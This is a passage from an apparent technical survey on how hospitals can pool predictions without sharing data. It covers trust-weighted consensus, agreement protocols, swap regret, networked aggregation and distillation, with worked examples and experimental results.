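Without self-trust, A would split its trust 2/3 to B and 1/3 to C, and B and C would each split theirs equally between the other two. That gives A, B and C weights of 9/27, 10/27 and 8/27. Including self-trust divides these weights by 3/7, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively, which changes their ratio from 9:10:8 to 21:20:24 and moves C from last to first.

C can therefore take over the joint forecast without sending a false forecast. If it claims a self-trust of 0.98 and gives A and B 0.01 each, 8 becomes 400. C's weight rises to 400/441 = 0.91, and the joint forecast rises to 8.6 days. The others can't check the claim because it rests on C's private records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that a party's weight never exceeds the highest trust that anyone places in it, but that includes the trust the party places in itself.

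C could also arrive at a self-trust of 0.98 honestly. The method has each hospital test the models on its own training data, and a model often does much better on the records it was trained on than on new ones. If C's model is off by about 0.2 days on C's own past patients, its MSE there is 0.04 and 1/MSE is 25. A's and B's models each get 1/4, so C's self-trust is 25/25.5, or 0.98. A model that had memorised its records exactly would have an MSE of zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Each hospital should therefore test its own model only on records it kept out of training.

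If the parties only want an accurate forecast, they have no reason to exaggerate. Como and colleagues model this as a game in which each party chooses how much to trust itself, aiming to make its own final estimate as accurate as possible. When all the parties differ in accuracy, every stable outcome gives them the best possible weights, which are proportional to 1 over their error variance. If two parties tie as the most accurate, there can also be a bad outcome in which each insists on its own answer. The result assumes that errors are independent and that everyone wants to estimate the same quantity. It wouldn't hold if the hospitals were paid according to their weight, because C would then gain by claiming 0.98.

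One simple protection is to leave out self-trust, which gives 6.2 days in the example. But then a real specialist cannot raise its own weight when the other parties have too few relevant patients to recognise its expertise. Another protection is to use averages that limit any single party's influence.

### What the theorem assumes

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that with enough data their method arrives at the inverse-MSE weights. Every hospital's dataset grows, and so does the number of similar records it uses, but more slowly. Then

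$$w_k \to \frac{1/\text{MSE}^*_k}{\sum_j 1/\text{MSE}^*_j},$$

where $\text{MSE}^*_k$ is the expected squared error of model $k$ for patients exactly like the new one. As the datasets grow, the most similar records get closer and closer to the new patient, so all the hospitals end up measuring the same thing and their rows of trust weights become identical. One round of averaging is then enough to reach agreement. C's self-trust also stops being a problem, provided C is honest, because it equals the trust that A and B have in C.

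The proof requires that every hospital has patients like the new one and that measurements relate to the outcome in the same way everywhere. Discharge policies probably break the second condition for length of stay. If C keeps the same kind of patient longer than A does, A's test correctly gives C a lower score, C's test does the same to A, and no amount of data will make their rows of trust weights match. The method still produces a single forecast, which falls between the right answer for A and the right answer for C. A would do better to stop after the first round, which uses only A's own trust weights and gives a forecast of 5.3 days.

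A second theorem states that these weights are the best possible if, close to the new case, each model's errors average zero and no two models' errors are correlated. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say in a footnote that independence is hard to check, but suggest that it may hold roughly for different models built from independent data. A could try, since it has every model's errors on its own records. But if it measures a correlation of 0.6 on ten records, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9.

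Independent data would not be enough in any case. The errors are differences from the actual outcome, and all the models face the same outcome. If the patient catches an infection on the ward and stays three days longer than anyone could have foreseen, every forecast is three days further out. (The conditions are also nearly empty if read literally. At the new case itself each model gives one fixed number. If its average error there is zero, that number is the true expected stay, so all the models agree and the weights make no difference.)

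The shared chance variation makes the weights too equal. The three models from the start have their own errors, with variances of 1, 4 and 4. If the length of stay also varies unpredictably with a variance of 4, the measured MSEs will be 5, 8 and 8, and the weights will be 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28 instead of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The avoidable part of the error is then 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the best weights and 1.0 for the plain average.

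The same effect can make models look more alike than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. If three forecasters put an event at 60% and it doesn't happen, all three miss by 0.6 in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently. Some of the 0.77 must come from this. The rough estimates of quantities avoid this problem because each quantity has a fixed true value.

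### What the experiments found

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues saw their largest gain on synthetic data. Five parties each had 200 records from a different but overlapping region, and each fitted a straight line to an S-shaped curve. The consensus method had an MSE of 0.00046, less than a fiftieth of the plain average's. The best single model did worse than the average, with an MSE of 0.05. A fixed weighting of straight lines can only produce another straight line, but weights that change from case to case can follow the curve. This set-up suits the method because every party is an expert in its own region. The gain shrank when the regions overlapped more.

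In the same test, the error from repeated averaging was 20 times lower than the error from averaging the trust weights each model received and using those once. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues have no theory for this. One likely reason is that repetition gives more weight to the judgements of parties that others trust. A party with no records near the new case tests the models on the wrong kind of case, so its judgement then counts for less.

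The gains on real data were smaller and varied a lot. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues split five public datasets between parties, with half of the records partly sorted by outcome so that the parties' data differed. The table shows how much higher the MSE was for three alternatives than for the consensus method when each party used ridge regression, a simple linear model. The last two alternatives had the advantage of an extra labelled test set as large as one party's data.

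| Data | Plain average | Fixed weights from the test set | Weights from the test cases nearest the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 12% | 10% | 3% |
| Financial reports | 0.1% | 0.2% | −0.1% |
| Abalone (a shellfish) | 4% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Computer activity | 96% | 90% | 0.8% |
| Release years of songs | 0.6% | 0.9% | −0.2% |

The consensus method beat the plain average in all 15 combinations of data and model, by 0.1% to 96%. It also beat the locally weighted method in 12 of the 15, mostly by less than 1%, even though that method had extra data. This second comparison is the most useful one for the hospitals because it suggests that testing on each other's records is a good substitute for a shared test set. Sorting by outcome also breaks the theorem's assumption about the link between measurements and outcome, so the method tolerates some violation of it. But the test cases came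 from the pooled data, so the results don't show how well a joint forecast would serve a hospital with its own discharge policy.

The gain over plain averaging held from 2 to 128 parties, and with 128 parties each had only about 30 abalone records.

### Error bars from leaving parties out

A joint forecast of 6.5 days may depend heavily on one hospital. To measure this, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a *jackknife*, which removes one party at a time, rescales the remaining trust weights so that each row adds up to 1, and recalculates the forecast. If $p_{-i}$ is the forecast without party $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average of these forecasts, the standard error is

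$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_i (p_{-i} - \bar p)^2}.$$

In the example, the forecast is 7.9 days without A, 6.5 without B and 5.0 without C, which gives a standard error of 1.7 days. Computing this error requires no new queries, because every trust weight and forecast is already available.

C's false claim also raises the jackknife standard error, to 2.6. With a self-trust of 0.98, the joint forecast is 8.6 days, but it drops to 5.0 without C. An honest specialist can produce the same pattern. On the artificial data, the error bars were widest at the edges, where only one party had relevant records. A wide error bar is therefore a reason to look at the case, but is not evidence of cheating by itself.

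A narrow bar means only that no single hospital affects the forecast much. The forecast can still be inaccurate. If all the hospitals miss the same thing, such as whether the patient has help at home, removing any one of them changes little.

### Learning whom to trust

LNTrust (Learned Neighbor Trust), the method by Lanier and colleagues in which parties exchange only queries and soft answers, has no common forecast. Each party learns its own weights for its neighbours and itself, so the weight C gives itself can't affect A's result. The weights also don't depend on the case, which is a disadvantage compared with the consensus method. If A gives B more weight than C, it does so for lung patients too.

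LNTrust is for choosing between labels. A sets aside some labelled cases, sends them to its neighbours without the labels, and works out six statistics for each neighbour:

- its average accuracy over the classes;
- its accuracy when each class counts as much as it occurs at A;
- how far its mix of classes overlaps with A's;
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixes, which is large if A often sees a class that the neighbour hardly ever predicts;
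- how evenly its predictions are spread over the classes, which is low for a specialist;
- how many other parties it is connected to.

A can't see the neighbour's training data, so it infers the mix of classes from the neighbour's answers to unlabelled cases. A small neural network turns the six numbers into a score $g$, and the trust weight is $e^{g}$ divided by the sum of $e^{g}$ over all the candidates. A trains the network so that the weighted combination of answers fits the labels A set aside.

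The table adds two more tests with 50 parties to the earlier CIFAR-10 results, one on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and one on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of land. It compares LNTrust against parties that work alone and against DML, in which the parties train on each other's answers but predict alone.

| Test | Alone | DML | LNTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixed architectures | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
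| CIFAR-100, mixed architectures | 0.550 | 0.569 | 0.615 |
| EuroSAT, parties by region | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, one architecture | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.844 |

Part of the gain comes from training on the neighbours' answers rather than from weighting them. On EuroSAT the whole gain came from that training, since each party's own model did as well alone as the combination. On CIFAR-10 with mixed architectures, Lanier and colleagues switched off the joint training and the weighted combination still reached 0.843, so weighting alone accounts for 5 of the 7 points gained.

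It is less clear that the learning matters. With joint training on, weights based on each neighbour's accuracy in each class reached 0.849, not far from LNTrust's 0.865. Weights fitted directly to the set-aside cases, without using the statistics, reached only 0.812, presumably because they overfitted the few cases available. With joint training off, removing the three statistics that need unlabelled cases lowered accuracy only from 0.843 to 0.842. A hospital could probably get most of the benefit by weighting its neighbours by their accuracy on its own cases.

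Lanier and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned weights can fall short of the best ones. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of set-aside cases, but with 200 cases and five candidates it is larger than the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments, which covered only images and assumed that neighbours answer honestly.

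The price of LNTrust is labelled data. A case that A uses to judge its neighbours can't also train A's model. Each party had about 1,000 labelled cases, and Lanier and colleagues varied how many of them went to testing:

| Cases set aside | Accuracy of the combination | Accuracy of the party's own model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.822 | 0.811 |
| 100 | 0.841 | 0.819 |
| 200 | 0.865 | 0.829 |
| 300 | 0.855 | 0.825 |

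With 50 cases, the trust network put a high weight on the party's own model and little on its neighbours' models. Without joint training, the party's own model scored 0.777, against 0.791 for parties that used all their labelled cases for training. Combining the models more than made up for this loss. In the main tests, the set-aside cases came from a spare labelled pool, and each party then gave up the same number of training cases. A real hospital has no spare pool and would have to hold back its own cases from the start.

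A needs the others' models most for the patients it has seen least, but it can't test the models on those patients. It can widen the test to include less similar patients, or rely on B's and C's tests and accept the risk that their discharge policies differ. It can also start from equal weights and move away from them only as discharged patients accumulate. Wang and colleagues describe methods of this kind, which pull the estimated weights towards equality.

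## Exchanging predictions in rounds when parties know different things

In a vertical split, hospitals hold different facts about the same patient. A hospital's single prediction may leave out the fact that another hospital needs, and no weighting of the hospitals' predictions can recover it.

Suppose a blood value is either high (+1) or low (−1), with equal chances. B has measured it on a machine that was off by +1 or −1, also with equal chances. B's reading is the sum of the two, so it is −2, 0 or 2. A has no reading but knows the machine's error, because its technicians service the machine. B's best forecast is half its reading, which is correct when the reading is −2 or 2. A reading of 0 is equally likely for both blood values, so B forecasts 0 and is off by 1. B's mean squared error is therefore 1/2. A's best forecast is always 0, because the machine's error is independent of the blood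 value. No way of combining the two forecasts can beat B's alone, since A's never changes.

If the hospitals take turns, they get the exact value. B sends half its reading, and A doubles that number and subtracts the error. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, use this example to prove that parties sometimes have to respond to each other's predictions, however cleverly someone combines their first ones. (They put B's error at 1/4, but half of all readings are 0 and each of those costs 1.)

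### How quickly two forecasters agree

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. They must have a *common prior*, meaning that before they saw any evidence, they agreed on the probability of every possible state of the world. Their current estimates must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Under these conditions the estimates are equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

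Two people can get there by talking. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if they announce their estimates in turn, each taking account of what the other has just announced, they end up with the same number after finitely many steps. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, worked out how long this takes. After at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages, the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at most δ. (This δ has nothing to do with differential privacy.) To agree within 0.1 in nine cases out of ten, 1,000 messages are always enough, whether each person knows ten facts or ten million.

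The proof tracks the average squared estimate. When B updates on A's number, B's average squared estimate exceeds A's by exactly the average squared difference between the two estimates. As long as they still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises this average by more than δε². The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average can't exceed 1, and such disagreement can last for at most 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson also showed that two-bit messages lead to agreement in a number of messages of the same order. Each message only has to indicate whether the sender's estimate is above, below or close to what an outsider who had followed the whole conversation would expect.

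Hospitals can't use this result directly, because models trained on different records have no common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces the prior with *calibration*, a condition a hospital can check against past outcomes. When a calibrated model gives patients a 0.7 chance of readmission, about 70% of them are readmitted. The version for conversations requires this to hold separately for each number the other hospital has just sent. This still leaves open when the estimate the two hospitals agree on is close to correct, a question *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) raises about Aaronson's result.

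### Agreeing without pooling what they know

Suppose there are only two blood types, equally common, and a transfusion goes wrong exactly when the patient's type differs from the donor's. Hospital A knows the patient's type and hospital B knows the donor's. Each puts the risk at 1/2, because the type it doesn't know is equally likely to match or not. Aumann's conditions hold, and the exchange ends immediately because the predictions already agree. But if either hospital revealed the type it knows, the other could predict the outcome with certainty. The outcome is the *exclusive-or* of two random bits, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are the same.

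Ideal forecasters fail this way only when the two patient types are equally common. If 60% of patients have type 1, B's estimate is 0.4 for a type 1 donor and 0.6 for a type 2 donor, so A can read the donor's type from the estimate and work out the answer. But if the share is 50.1%, B's estimates are 0.499 and 0.501. Rounded to two decimals, both become 0.50, and A can no longer tell the donor's type.

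Now suppose a patient stays $y = a + b$ days longer than usual, where $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1 at random. Hospital A knows only $a$, and hospital B knows only $b$. Since $b$ is 0 on average, A predicts $a$. B adds $b$ to A's prediction and replies with $a + b$, which is exact. When $a$ and $b$ are both +1, repeated averaging with trust weights can't produce the correct answer of 2, because each hospital's first forecast is 1 and any weighted average of 1 and 1 is 1.

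A's prediction has also revealed $a$ to B, and A can subtract $a$ from B's reply to learn $b$. In the transfusion case, the predictions revealed nothing, so the hospitals gained nothing from exchanging them. Exchanging predictions helps only to the extent that they reveal private facts, so a hospital that takes part should expect to disclose some.

Agreement is known to imply accuracy when the parties' facts are *substitutes*, meaning that B's facts are less useful to someone who already has A's, as when two hospitals have run similar tests. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves that parties with such facts are close to the truth whenever they are close to agreement. The two blood types are the opposite case, since each is useless without the other. The condition is not necessary for accuracy, though. It also fails for the machine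 with the known error, because B's reading removes half of the squared error on its own and all of it once A's fact is available, yet that conversation still ends with the right answer.

### Regret and swap regret

Collina and colleagues use a weaker condition and a protocol that hospitals could run with ordinary learning algorithms. They measure success by *regret*, the squared error of a series of predictions minus that of the best fixed rule in some class, chosen with hindsight. They also need *swap regret*, a stricter measure that makes the same comparison separately for each value that was predicted.

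The difference shows up in the earlier example of a patient who is in danger only if a scan and a blood test are both abnormal. A has the scan and B has the blood test. Take four patients, one for each combination:

| Scan | Blood test | In danger | A's prediction | B's best rule on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
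| Normal | Normal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's predictions have a total squared error of 0.5, and so does B's best rule. A's predictions therefore have no regret against any rule that uses only the scan or only the blood test. But for the two patients to whom A gave 0.5, the blood test shows which one is in danger, so B could cut the error on them from 0.5 to 0. This means A's predictions have swap regret against B's rules.

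If $\hat y_t$ is the prediction for patient $t$, $y_t$ the outcome, $x_t$ the facts and $h$ a rule from the class, the swap regret is

$$\sum_t (\hat y_t - y_t)^2 - \sum_v \min_h \sum_{t:\,\hat y_t = v} (h(x_t) - y_t)^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the predicted values. A's predictions have a swap regret of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 against B's rules.

This example also shows that low overall regret is not enough. The best linear rule that uses both tests has an average squared error of 1/16, half the 1/8 for A's predictions. So predictions can be as good as anything either hospital could do alone and still be clearly worse than a simple joint rule.

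### The protocol for patients who arrive one by one

In the *online* version, the hospitals learn as they go.

1. A patient arrives, and each hospital looks up its own facts.
2. A sends B a prediction between 0 and 1.
3. B replies with a prediction that draws on its own facts and on A's number.
4. They go on in turn for a fixed number of rounds, $K$, even if their numbers match earlier.
5. The last number is the joint prediction. When both hospitals learn the outcome, they update their models.

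Each hospital keeps a separate model for each combination of a round in which it sends a prediction and a range for the other hospital's last prediction. If A receives 0.43 in round 2, it uses the model trained only on patients for whom B's round 2 prediction was, say, between 0.4 and 0.5. Within its own group of patients, each model must have low swap regret against rules that use the hospital's own data. Collina and colleagues show how to turn any standard online learning method with low regret into one that meets this requirement.

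The proof first shows that, as in Aaronson's argument, the hospitals can't keep disagreeing. In at least one round, the share of patients for whom the new prediction differs from the previous one by more than ε is at most $1/(2K\varepsilon^2)$, plus a term for imperfect learning. With 1,000 rounds and ε = 0.1, the first term is 5%. In that round, A's predictions are nearly the same as B's, so a single set of predictions has low swap regret against both hospitals' rules. Under a condition on those rules, low swap regret against both classes implies low regret against the best *joint* rule, which uses all the facts. The hospitals don't know which round this was, but the squared error can't rise much afterwards, so they can safely use the last round's predictions.

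The average squared error of the joint predictions is therefore at most that of the best joint rule plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of patients $T$ grows. The number of rounds has to grow too, but more slowly than the number of patients. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the patients, so new patients don't have to resemble earlier ones. But it assumes that both hospitals follow the protocol honestly.

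Separate models use up data quickly. With 1,000 rounds and ten ranges, A would have to train about 5,000 of them.

### Which joint rules the hospitals can match

The rules must satisfy a condition called *weak learning*. For every possible mix of patients, if a joint rule beats the best constant prediction, at least one hospital must have a rule based on its own facts that also beats that constant, even if only slightly.

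Linear rules of limited size meet the condition. So does any class of joint rules in which each rule adds a function of A's facts to a function of B's, provided the functions are bounded and shrinking one or adding a constant to it gives another function in the same class. If the best joint rule beats the constant by γ in mean squared error, one of the hospitals can beat the constant on its own by at least $\gamma^2/(16C^2)$, where $C$ limits the size of the functions. In the example with the faulty machine, A has no useful rule but B does, which is enough to meet the condition.

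The transfusion example violates the condition because the joint rule "trouble if the types differ" is always right, but neither hospital alone can do better than always predicting 1/2. If the hospitals limit the joint class to linear rules, the guarantee applies again but doesn't help, because the best linear rule also always predicts 1/2.

Collina and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary for their approach. For any classes that fail it, there is a set of patients for whom both hospitals can settle on the same constant prediction and neither has swap regret, even though a joint rule does better. This limit doesn't apply if the hospitals can send something other than predictions, since A could tell B the patient's blood type.

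*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies messages other than forecasts. It constructs cases in which the parties immediately agree on an action but earn very little. If the best possible exchange takes ten bits, the reward can be as low as 0.03 out of a possible 1. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds a short exchange with nearly the desired reward whenever a short one exists. The length of the exchange doesn't depend on how many different records each party might hold, but the algorithm needs the probability of every possible pair of records in advance. With 30 yes-or-no facts per patient, each hospital has about a billion possible records, so the algorithm is infeasible for ordinary patient files. Its messages also directly tell the other hospital which group a patient's record belongs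 to.

### Training on past patients

The *batch* version suits hospitals that already have outcomes for patients they have both treated. Both hospitals need the outcomes, and they must link their records first.

B trains a model on its own facts, rounds the predictions to a grid with $m$ steps between 0 and 1, and sends A one number per patient. A groups the patients by B's number and trains a model on its own facts within each group. If the model's mean squared error in a group is more than $1/m^2$ below that of B's number, A uses the model there. Otherwise it repeats B's number. A then sends its predictions to B, which does the same, and they stop when a round changes no predictions. For a new patient, they repeat the exchange with their saved models.

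In the scan and blood test example, B starts by sending 0.5 for abnormal blood and 0 otherwise. The predictions of 0 are already correct. Where B sent 0.5, the scan decides the outcome, so A changes the prediction to 1 or 0. A's first reply is therefore exact, although the theorem guarantees only that the predictions will match the best linear rule, which has an error of 1/16.

The guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice. On the training records, the final error is at most $8C\sqrt{3/m}$ above that of the best joint linear rule. Even with the smallest $C$ the theorem allows, 1/2, this bound is at least 0.25 unless $m$ exceeds 768. A constant prediction of 0.5 never has a mean squared error above 0.25, so with a coarser grid the theorem guarantees nothing better than a constant. With $m$ = 768, the limit on the number of rounds is about 590,000. The number of records the theorem requires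 to cover new patients also grows faster than the seventh power of $m$. Real conversations may well finish in a handful of rounds, like the one about the scan, but Collina and colleagues ran no experiments to test this.

### Who should talk to whom

With more than two hospitals, someone has to decide who sends predictions to whom. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) study networks of models in which predictions travel in one direction only. Each model fits a linear rule to some of the measurements and to the predictions of its *parents*, the models that feed into it, then passes on only its own prediction. One hospital can own several models, so a back-and-forth exchange between hospitals A and B is roughly a chain of models owned by A, B, A, B and so on.

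The order in which the hospitals forecast can matter. In their version of the faulty machine, the hospital that knows only the error goes first, forecasts 0 and passes on nothing useful. If the hospital with the reading goes first, the next one gets the exact answer.

In a *hub-and-spokes* network, every hospital sends its forecast to a central one, which combines them. Kearns and colleagues show that the error of this network can stay above a fixed level however many hospitals take part, even if a perfect linear rule exists. Lengthening the network's longest path does help. If every $M$ consecutive models on a path of $D$ models together see all the measurements, the last model's error exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most an amount of order $M/\sqrt{D}$.

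*Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (2026) gives a sharper result for such paths. Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*: in the worst case, the error may not fall at all until the path has on the order of $M^2$ models, where $M^2$ is 25 for five hospitals taking turns, and after that it falls in proportion to $M^2/D$.

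Bateni and colleagues then ask how to design the network when each model has access to one measurement. With three or more measurements and one parent per model, no finite chain is exact for every dataset. The single number each model passes on must be both a forecast and a summary of everything before it. Even if the designer knows the data and chooses the best order, the worst-case remaining error falls only in proportion to $1/D$.

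With two parents per model, a suitable network always reaches the best linear rule exactly. For $d$ measurements, the longest path has to be of order $d$ when the designer knows the data in advance, and of order $d \log d$ when one network must work for all data. Both designs need on the order of $d^2$ models, and no network can work with a smaller order. The constant is very large for two parents because the design replaces each three-parent model with a group of two-parent models, so three parents are the more sensible choice.

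This is a good reason to let each hospital receive predictions from two or three others instead of passing one number down a line. But the exact result assumes that every model fits its rule to the true distribution of patients. Models trained on a few hundred records pass on their estimation errors, and a network with $d^2$ models has many places where such errors can arise. Because the rules are linear, no network of this kind solves the transfusion example.

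### What experiments have found

Kearns and colleagues tested chains and trees of models on two real datasets. As the networks got deeper, the error quickly approached that of a model with all the measurements. Models that received input from more models also tended to be more accurate, although the worst-case theory does not guarantee this. These results are the best evidence that a few rounds may be enough on ordinary data, where facts rarely cancel each other out as neatly as in constructed mathematical examples.

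Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, studied whether parties should exchange soft or hard answers. One of their test problems has three hidden values, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, each +1 or −1 at random. A knows $b_1$ and $b_3$, and B knows $b_2$. The probability that the right answer is "yes" is

$$0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1 b_2 + 0.10\,b_1 b_2 b_3.$$

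Suppose the values are +1, −1 and +1. A begins with 0.70, from which B infers that $b_1$ is +1. B replies 0.55, from which A infers that $b_2$ is −1. A ends on 0.45, so the best answer is "no". If they exchange only their preferred answers, A begins with "yes", and B repeats it because 0.55 is still above one half. A learns nothing about $b_2$ and stays with "yes". Over all combinations, exchanging only answers leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time. As the theory predicts, small neural networks trained on a five-round version kept reducing their error when they exchanged probabilities but stalled when they exchanged only answers.

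The second test was a maze of 6 by 6 squares. Two models each saw half of the squares and had to agree on the next move. Small networks trained for the task became more successful over four rounds when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged moves. When the researchers distorted the probabilities to make them overconfident or to pull them towards the other model's last message, performance collapsed over the rounds. A small correction network that took the current and previous probabilities as inputs restored nearly all of the performance.

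General-purpose language models did much worse. Stating probabilities in words was no better than naming a move for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. A correction learned from 100 solved mazes at least doubled the success rate after four rounds for all four models, but the rate stayed far below that of the small trained networks. Sending the other model the full written response, including its reasoning, brought success close to zero in the two models tested this way, one of which was GPT-5.4-nano, which solves more than 85% of the mazes when it sees the whole map.

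Part of the gain from the correction arose simply because the exit was always at the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude fix that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the learned correction with GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse with GPT-5. The results support checking stated probabilities against known outcomes before relying on them, but they are weak evidence that language models can pool facts by exchanging numbers.

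Hospitals with ordinary predictive models can easily test this on past patients they have both treated. B sends its predictions, A adds them as an input to its own model, and B does the same with A's new predictions. As with trust weights, each hospital should make these predictions with a model that wasn't trained on those patients. The hospitals can stop when another round no longer lowers the error on patients they kept out of training altogether.

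## Training one's own model on other parties' answers

When hospitals share only their models' answers, hospital A has to query the others for every new patient. It can avoid this through *distillation*, training a model on the answers of other models. A asks the others about a fixed set of cases, trains its own model on their answers, and then predicts alone. If the cases come from a public collection, A doesn't reveal any of its own patients' data.

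Training one's own model on the answers also takes fewer queries. If A admits 20,000 patients a year and asks four hospitals about each, it sends 80,000 queries every year. Asking them about 10,000 shared cases takes 40,000 queries, and A only has to do this once.

A's model picks up only part of what the other parties' models have learned. In Lanier and colleagues' tests of LNTrust, a party's own model kept about half of the gain on CIFAR-10 with mixed architectures, but less than 1 of the 6.5 points gained on CIFAR-100. A's model also doesn't benefit from later improvements to C's model.

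### From answers to a trained model

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. A chooses cases whose outcomes it doesn't know, such as scans that no specialist has read.
2. It sends them to the other hospitals and collects their answers.
3. It combines the answers for each case, with equal weights or with trust weights.
4. It drops the cases on which the combined answer is too uncertain.
5. It trains its model on its own records plus the remaining cases, using the combined answers as if they were outcomes.

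Suppose five hospitals give one scan a 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.9 chance of showing pneumonia. The average is 0.88, so a filter set at 0.8 keeps the scan. If they give another scan 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the filter drops it. With $C$ possible labels, Lanier and colleagues require the highest combined probability to exceed both a fixed floor and $1/C$ plus a margin. Without the floor, the requirement would be very weak when there are many labels.

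*Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies of distillation between parties and credits Jeong and colleagues with first exploring the idea. In FedMD, an early and widely used method, parties with different model architectures answer questions about a shared public dataset.

### Trust based on agreement

*Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus* (Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi, 2023) adds trust weights to this procedure. Mendler-Dünner's earlier method sets the weights by testing models on patients whose outcomes are known. In this procedure, the shared cases may come from a different population than any party's own records, so such tests could be misleading. Each party instead weights the others by how closely their answers to the shared cases match its own.

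In every round, each party sends its soft answers on the shared cases $X^*$ to all the others. Party $i$ combines the answers $f_j(x)$ into a target for each case,

$$\psi_i(x) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, f_j(x),$$

and trains its model to make the following loss small:

$$\text{loss on its own records} + \lambda \cdot \text{dist}\big(f_i(X^*),\, \psi_i\big).$$

The second part, the *disagreement term*, measures the distance between the party's answers and the target, using cross-entropy for labels and squared distance for numbers. The constant λ sets how heavily disagreement counts compared with errors on the party's own records. Fan and colleagues let the parties train alone for five rounds and then set λ to 0.5 in all their main experiments.

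The trust weights come from

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{n^*}\sum_{x \in X^*} \frac{1}{H(f_i(x))}\,\cos\big(f_i(x), f_j(x)\big), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\gamma_{ij}}{\sum_k \gamma_{ik}},$$

where $n^*$ is the number of shared cases. The cosine is 1 when two answers are identical and falls as they diverge. Answers of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a cosine of 0.99, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have 0.22. $H$ is the entropy, which is low when party $i$ is sure of its answer, so cases on which it is confident count more. The effect can be extreme. A case that party $i$ answers with 0.999 counts about 85 times as much as one it answers with 0.6.

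Fan and colleagues prove that the parties end up with the same answers on the shared cases if the link between measurements and outcome is the same for every party, each model is flexible enough to fit its own records and the targets exactly, and each party gives every other party some positive weight. Under these conditions, each round replaces every party's answers with a weighted average of all the answers, as in DeGroot's model. Strictly, the weights must also not shrink towards zero too fast, or the averaging stalls before the parties agree. As the answers converge, all the cosines approach 1 and the trust weights become equal.

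The theorem covers only the shared cases. In one example, three parties fitted flexible curves to noisy points from different regions. After 20 rounds, their curves agreed at the shared points but still differed further out, and their parameters differed too. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agreed answers are right.

The experiments split CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 unevenly among ten parties, and also used images of eight kinds of skin lesion from six hospitals. In a second version, some parties (two of the ten in the CIFAR tests) trained on wrong labels, and the scores are averages over the other parties.

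| Data | Alone | Federated averaging | Plain average of answers | Trust weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.475 | 0.542 | 0.618 | 0.612 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.178 | 0.261 | 0.311 | 0.308 |
| Skin images | 0.248 | 0.279 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| CIFAR-10, some wrong labels | 0.470 | 0.541 | 0.596 | 0.608 |
| CIFAR-100, some wrong labels | 0.171 | 0.254 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| Skin images, some wrong labels | 0.217 | 0.229 | 0.247 | 0.269 |

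Training on other parties' answers beat working alone by 4 to 14 points. Most of that gain came from the exchange itself. Trust weights made no real difference when every party had good labels, and added 1 to 2 points when some had poor labels. The skin scores are low in any case, since guessing among eight classes would give 0.125.

These scores measure accuracy on the shared cases. The models never saw the true labels, but unlike federated averaging, they trained on those same images with the parties' joint answers as targets. The results therefore show that the parties can label a shared collection well together, but they are much weaker evidence of how A's model would do on future patients.

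### Models that share a mistake

Trust based on agreement fails when most models are wrong in the same way. Suppose the shared cases are elderly patients who live alone, and all of them return to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals A and B have treated few such patients and put the chance at 0.3. Hospital E, which has many elderly patients, puts it at 0.95. The plain average of the three estimates is 0.52, so the hospitals would correctly predict a return.

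With Fan and colleagues' weights, A's cosine similarity is 1 with B and 0.44 with E, so A gives itself and B a weight of 0.41 each and E 0.18. If the models fit their targets exactly, A and B move to 0.42 and E to 0.65 after one round. With more rounds, all three settle at 0.49, and the prediction becomes "no return". If A had tested the three models on a few past patients of this kind, it would have found that E's was the best.

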